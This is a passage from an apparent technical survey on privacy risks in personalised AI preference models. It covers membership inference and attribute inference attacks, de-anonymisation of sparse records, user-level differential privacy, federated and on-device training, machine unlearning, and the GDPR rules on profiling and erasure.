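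A developer could delete a user's preference pairs after turning them into a vector, but the vector has meaning only for the encoder or basis it was fitted to. If the developer retrains the basis, they need the original pairs to refit everyone's weights. Developers therefore have an ongoing reason to keep the raw record, even in designs that don't use it day to day.

Replacing names with identifiers doesn't make a preference record untraceable either. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used the identifiers from the study two years earlier to look up each returning participant's weights. The participants had agreed to this, but it worked because someone still had the list matching identifiers to people.

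Deployed assistants have mostly stored what they remember about users as text. By April 2025, ChatGPT's memory had two parts: saved memories, which users could read and delete one at a time, and information that the system drew from past conversations. Deleting a conversation did not delete the memories saved from it. This form of memory is closer to the written profiles of PLUS than to a vector. Users can check text for errors, but text also makes explicit what a vector only implies. PRISM-X's participants were less comfortable with the use of their chat history than with the use of ratings they gave on purpose.

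*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) argues that personalisation depends on inferring preferences, so such inference is not a privacy violation in itself. It becomes a problem when a system infers sensitive information that the task doesn't need, particularly if the system keeps that information or reuses it elsewhere.

### Telling whether someone's data was used

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a model was trained on a particular record or a particular person's data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a chatbot was trained on feedback from patients at one clinic, finding that someone's feedback was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there.

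The attack in Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, is aimed at preference data. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most of all for the pairs it trained on. The attacker therefore compares the trained policy π with the original model π₀ by computing

π(chosen|x)/π₀(chosen|x) − π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x),

and takes a high value as a sign that the pair was in the training data. The table gives the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random pair from outside the training data, where guessing gives 0.50. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of ordinary RLHF.

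| | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | Film reviews, DPO | Film reviews, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The film-review task only required positive reviews. Mistral passed 90% accuracy within the first fifth of a pass through the data, so it could learn the task with little memorisation of individual pairs. Answering Stack Exchange questions is harder, and the attack worked on every model trained with DPO for that task.

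A score of 0.93 doesn't measure how many outsiders an attacker would wrongly flag, so it can't be read as a success rate. The attacker also needs the complete pair and access to the original model. The low PPO figures describe the policy, which is not trained directly on the pairs. The experiment did not attack the reward model, which is trained on them. P-DPO, the method behind PRISM-X, probably shares DPO's weakness, though nobody has measured this.

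Published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how well an attacker could tell which pairs a personalised reward model was trained on. Suppose the attacker knows a user's fitted weights and guesses that a pair was in the training data whenever the model predicts the choice correctly. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on Community Alignment and measured 99.5% accuracy on training choices and 61% on new ones. On an even mix of the two, the attacker would be right (99.5 + 39)/2, or about 69%, of the time. Against their own method, with accuracies of 72.5% and 67%, the attacker would be right only 53% of the time. Regularisation that stops a model from memorising its training pairs therefore helps privacy as well as accuracy.

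The closest evidence for whole users comes from recommender systems. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained an imitation recommender to learn how recommendations to members differ from those to non-members. Their attack scored up to 0.987 on the same measure when they knew the target's algorithm and had similar data.

Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, needed neither. The attacker opens an empty account to see what the system recommends to users with no history, then checks whether the target's recommendations are closer to those items or to the target's own history. Across five recommenders, the attack was right 79% to 99% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 5.9% of non-members as members.

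The attack works because members get personal recommendations and everyone else gets popular items. P-RLHF also treats unknown users differently, giving them the generic vector, so a similar attack might work there. It should work less well against VPL, whose encoder can also personalise answers for people outside the training data. A personalised answer from VPL would therefore reveal only that the system holds some of that person's choices.

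### Traits that nobody asked about

VPL, LoRe and PReF need no demographic details, but the preferences they learn can still give clues to a user's age, sex or politics, because tastes are often correlated with such traits. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another like detailed answers. Learning that someone likes detail multiplies the odds that they belong to the first group by 1.75. Five such tastes, if they are independent within each group, multiply the odds by about 16, which raises a 50% probability to 94%.

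Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tested this on recommender systems that had learned a vector for each user from ratings or listening records, without demographic information. An attacker who knew the traits of 80% of users trained a small network to predict those traits from the vectors, then applied it to the remaining users. The ranges below cover three kinds of recommender. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each category, so always guessing the larger group does not raise the score.

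| | Gender (guessing gives 50%) | Age in three bands (guessing gives 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, films | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| LFM-2B, music | 62–68% | 33–34% |
| Last.fm, music | 71–73% | 54–58% |

So leaving out demographics does not make a method private. How much personal information leaks depends on the data; attempts to predict age from LFM-2B failed, for example. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) found in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* that, given one Democrat and one Republican, a model using their Facebook likes could tell which was which 85% of the time.

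Nobody has run these tests on the user vectors of a personalised reward model, and the figures may not apply to them. MovieLens has about 165 ratings per user, while the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. Weights that can't predict a person's choices, like the individual ones Eldagla and colleagues fitted on PRISM and Community Alignment, will probably predict their politics poorly too. But if a VPL latent records what a user's prompts were about, it could reveal an illness without improving the reward model's predictions.

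The available defences differ widely in how much they reduce the quality of recommendations. Adding noise to the finished vectors reduced it by 59% on average. During training, RAID makes the vectors of different groups, such as men and women, follow the same distribution. This reduced quality by only 6% and made most attempts to infer gender no more accurate than guessing. But it requires data on users' gender, so a developer who avoids collecting demographic details can't use this defence, or even check whether it is needed.

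### Finding the person behind the record

Preference records are sparse, since each person judges only a tiny fraction of the available items, and this makes them easy to tell apart. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed this in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, using film ratings that Netflix had published, without names, for about 500,000 subscribers. Someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could single out that subscriber's record in 99% of cases. People discuss films in public, so an acquaintance or a review site could supply that much.

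With a fixed questionnaire, people are easier to identify from their answers when they disagree more, and disagreement is also what makes personalisation worthwhile. Sixteen comparisons have 65,536 possible patterns of answers. If every choice were an independent coin toss, a person among 1,000 users would have a 98% chance of a pattern that nobody else shared. If 90% of people gave the same answer to each question, two people would match on all sixteen about 4% of the time, and a person would share their pattern with about 40 others on average.

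When people write their own prompts, a single record may be enough to identify them. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the description.

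### Differential privacy for a whole user

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the output of a computation, whatever else they know. The user-level version compares two datasets that differ in everything one user contributed. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-private at the user level if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ.

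This guarantee requires a random procedure, so private training adds noise. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks the data was equally likely to contain your real record or a particular substitute. If δ is zero, seeing the output can raise the attacker's probability for the real record to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities | Attacker's certainty, starting from 50% |
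|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | at most 73% |
| 3 | 20 | at most 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | at most 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much worse. Still, a guarantee with ε = 8 rules out very little.

Many methods protect each record rather than each user. For someone who contributed 50 comparisons, protection of ε = 1 per record may weaken to ε = 50 for the person. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how protecting the whole user affects randomised response, the simplest private method, which reverses some choices before training. At ε = 3, a program that protects a single choice can report it truthfully 95% of the time. If it has to protect all 50 of a user's choices together at the same ε, it can report each one truthfully only e^(3/50)/(1 + e^(3/50)) of the time, or 51.5%, which is close to random.

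Methods also differ in which part of the record they protect. Zhang and colleagues protect only the choices and treat prompts and responses as public. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) contrasts such methods with Cho and Sun's method, which protects the prompt, both responses and the choice. Only a method like Cho and Sun's would help the engineer with Parkinson's, whose secret is in the prompt.

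### Why a user's weights cannot be made private by adding noise

LoRe's weights are never negative and sum to one. Two users' weights differ most when each user puts all the weight on a different basis reward, as in (1, 0) and (0, 1). The absolute differences then add up to 2, so replacing one user with another can change the list of weights by at most 2.

The Laplace mechanism makes a list of numbers private by adding random noise to each. The noise has density proportional to e^(−|t|/b), where the scale b has to be the largest possible total change in the list divided by ε. For ε = 1, b is 2, so the noise has an average size of 2, while no weight is larger than 1. For the user with a weight of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on warmth, warmth would have the larger weight 43% of the time after the noise is added, so the published weights would give almost no information about the user's taste.

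A better mechanism helps only a little. The program could publish just the name of the user's favourite basis reward, but with two to choose from, it could name the right one at most 73% of the time at ε = 1. This is because differential privacy requires the output to be much the same whoever the user is, but a personalised vector is useful only if it varies between users. The Laplace mechanism can't be applied to PReF or reward features unless the developer limits their weights, which are otherwise unbounded.

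Averaging LoRe weights over many users reduces the noise needed to protect each one. With 10,000 users, replacing one changes the average weights by at most 0.0002 in total, so noise of scale 0.0002 is enough. Differential privacy therefore suits what a system learns from all its users, but each user's own weights need some other protection.

### Keeping the weights on the device

The alternative is never to publish the weights. *Federated Conversational Recommender System* (2025) represents each user with a layer that is tuned on the user's own device and never sent to the server. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) does something similar for an assistant with 3 billion parameters. The developer trains it on synthetic data to recognise categories of preference, and the device then adjusts how much each category counts for its owner.

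A reward basis would suit this arrangement well. The server could generate several responses, compute the basis rewards for each and send everything to the device, which would only have to multiply ten or so numbers by the user's weights and display the highest-scoring response. The server would never receive the weights, but it would still see the prompt and, if the conversation continued, it would usually see which response the device had picked. Each pick provides much the same information as a preference pair, so the server could estimate the weights over many conversations. Running the whole model on the device avoids this but limits the model's size.

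### Adding noise only to the shared part

The basis, encoder or bank still has to be learned from many people's data, and this is where adding noise does the least harm. If the basis is trained with a user-level privacy guarantee and each device then fits its owner's weights to it, anyone who sees the basis learns little about any one user. The weights need no noise because nobody else sees them.

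The argument relies on the rule that further processing of a differentially private output can't weaken its privacy guarantee. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* lists the conditions for Cho and Sun's version. The model that generates the responses and the network that supplies the features must not depend on the private data, and nobody may go back to the raw records. Retraining on those records later therefore needs a new guarantee, whose ε is added to that of the first.

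Cho and Sun added noise while training a pooled reward model on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They froze a 2-billion-parameter language model and trained only a linear layer on top. They then had a public model write several responses and chose the one with the highest reward. The table shows how often each method ranked a test pair correctly. The two rival methods have no final reward score, so their rankings come from the policy's probabilities.

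| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Noise in DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Noise in the reward model and the policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Relaxing ε from 0.5 to 2 raised accuracy by less than a point, so the frozen features probably limited accuracy more than the noise did. Cho and Sun's theory also predicts that the error added by privacy shrinks quickly as data accumulate. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, learned from n comparisons, the error is proportional to d/n without privacy, and privacy adds a term proportional to d/(n²ε²). Doubling the data halves the first term and quarters the second. However, the guarantee protects each record individually, not all of a user's records together.

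Protecting whole users reduces performance more. Zhang and colleagues' method averages each user's gradients, discards users whose average is far from the others', and adds noise scaled to the spread of the remaining averages. On the Reddit summaries, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each, the resulting policy beat the model it started from 63% of the time at ε = 8. At ε = 3 it won only 39% of the time, so training had made the summaries worse.

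Both experiments trained pooled reward models. No published experiment seems to have measured how much performance a personalised one loses under user-level privacy. Zhang and colleagues' method would be an awkward starting point, because it discards the people whom personalisation is meant to serve. The method trains a model only if about 80% of pairs of users have similar gradients. If the sixty people who like brief answers and the forty who like detailed ones form two separate clusters, only 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²) are similar, and training stops. If the split is 90 to 10 instead, 82% of pairs are similar and training goes ahead, but the method removes any user who resembles fewer than half of the others, which would include all ten members of the minority.

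### Federated training

In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the changed parameters. A server averages them and sends out the new version, and the process repeats. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on personalised reward models, using 34 labellers of Reddit summaries. After the shared training, each labeller's copy was trained for 240 more steps on that person's pairs alone. Their variant, FedGD, groups labellers with similar preferences and draws on each group equally, so that large groups don't dominate.

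| Starting point, before each labeller's own steps | Qwen2, 0.5B | Qwen, 1.5B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared training | 54.6% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| Central training on pooled data | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Federated training | 63.0% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| FedGD | 64.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

Keeping the data on the devices did not reduce accuracy here and even seemed to improve it. Kim and colleagues explain this using simulated users split into four equal groups with opposed tastes. The centrally trained and federated models both started at about 50% accuracy, but after ten local steps the federated model reached 93% and the central one only 52%. They argue that the model on each device learns to detect what distinguishes two responses, such as humour, as well as which side its owner prefers. Averaging the models strengthens the shared ability to detect the difference while the opposed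 preferences cancel out, so a few local steps can then teach the model either preference.

The results on real people are less certain. With Gemma, central training did worse than no shared training, which suggests that the central model was a weak baseline. The test was also run only once, on 50 pairs per labeller (1,700 in total), so each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On Gemma, FedGD's lead over ordinary federated training is smaller than that. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) reports that federated training was about as fair as central training, but its model predicts the preferences of groups, not individuals.

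Federated training isn't private merely because the data stay put, since the updates carry information. Take a reward v · e, where e is a response's embedding and v is shared by everyone. One preference pair changes v in the direction

(1 − p)(e_chosen − e_rejected),

where p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice. A server that knows the two responses can read the choice from the sign. Averaging over many pairs blurs this without giving any guarantee.

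In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, the federated version of VPL, the raw preference pairs stay on each user's device. But the device sends the server the mean and variance of the user's latent, which summarise the user's preferences in 64 numbers (256 bytes). The server passes these numbers to other users' devices as part of their prior, and later uses the latents to train the chatbot.

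The usual remedy is to add noise to the updates. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) demonstrates a film recommender that keeps viewing histories on the device and adds noise with ε = 2 before the server combines the updates. The federated reward models above have not yet been tested with added noise, so their accuracy figures were obtained without a privacy guarantee.

### Deleting a user

One command can delete a person's weights, latent or written profile, and another can delete their raw pairs. Removing what the shared model learned from that person is much harder, because no parameter of the encoder or basis belongs to them alone. In the example of the sixty and the forty, the pooled share of brief answers would rise from 58.0% to 58.5% if one of the forty left. That effect is small, but there is no formula for subtracting it from a neural network, and a network that has memorised the person's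 pairs may retain far more about them than their effect on an average.

Some designs also spread copies of a user's preference data beyond that user's own record. P-GenRM evaluates responses using the histories of similar users, so a deleted user's choices must also be removed from other users' evaluations and from the prototypes. In the federated version of VPL, other users' devices have received the deleted user's latent.

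Retraining without the person's data is the only sure method, but repeating it for every request would take a great deal of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the data among several separately trained models and combining their predictions, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. The drawback for personalisation is that each model learns from fewer people. If 1,000 people with ten comparisons each are split among ten models, each model learns from only 100 people. At the variances assumed earlier, Barreto and colleagues' bound on the error of a single model then rises from 0.021 to 0.077.

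User-level differential privacy solves most of the deletion problem in advance. If ε is small, training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same shared model without the user's data, so there is little influence to remove later, but at ε = 8 the guarantee provides almost no assurance.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and its list of examples includes "personal preferences". Fitting a reward function to an identifiable user's choices closely matches that description, even without data on the user's age or sex. Replacing the user's name with an identifier doesn't change this, because the regulation still treats data as personal if someone could use additional information to link them to a person.

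Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for processing data that reveal political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data from which such facts can be inferred. A developer whose user vectors disclose users' politics could therefore be subject to these rules without having asked about politics.

Profiling is allowed within limits. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A model's choice of a brief answer over a detailed one would rarely have such effects, but the same preference vector might matter more if a company reused it for credit or hiring. Article 21 lets people object to profiling that a company bases on its legitimate interests.

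Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. This right clearly covers the stored pairs, weights and profile. It covers the shared encoder or basis only if that still contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people it learned from, either directly or through queries. The membership attacks on DPO are evidence relevant to that test. If a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use, the opinion allows regulators to order the deletion of the model itself.
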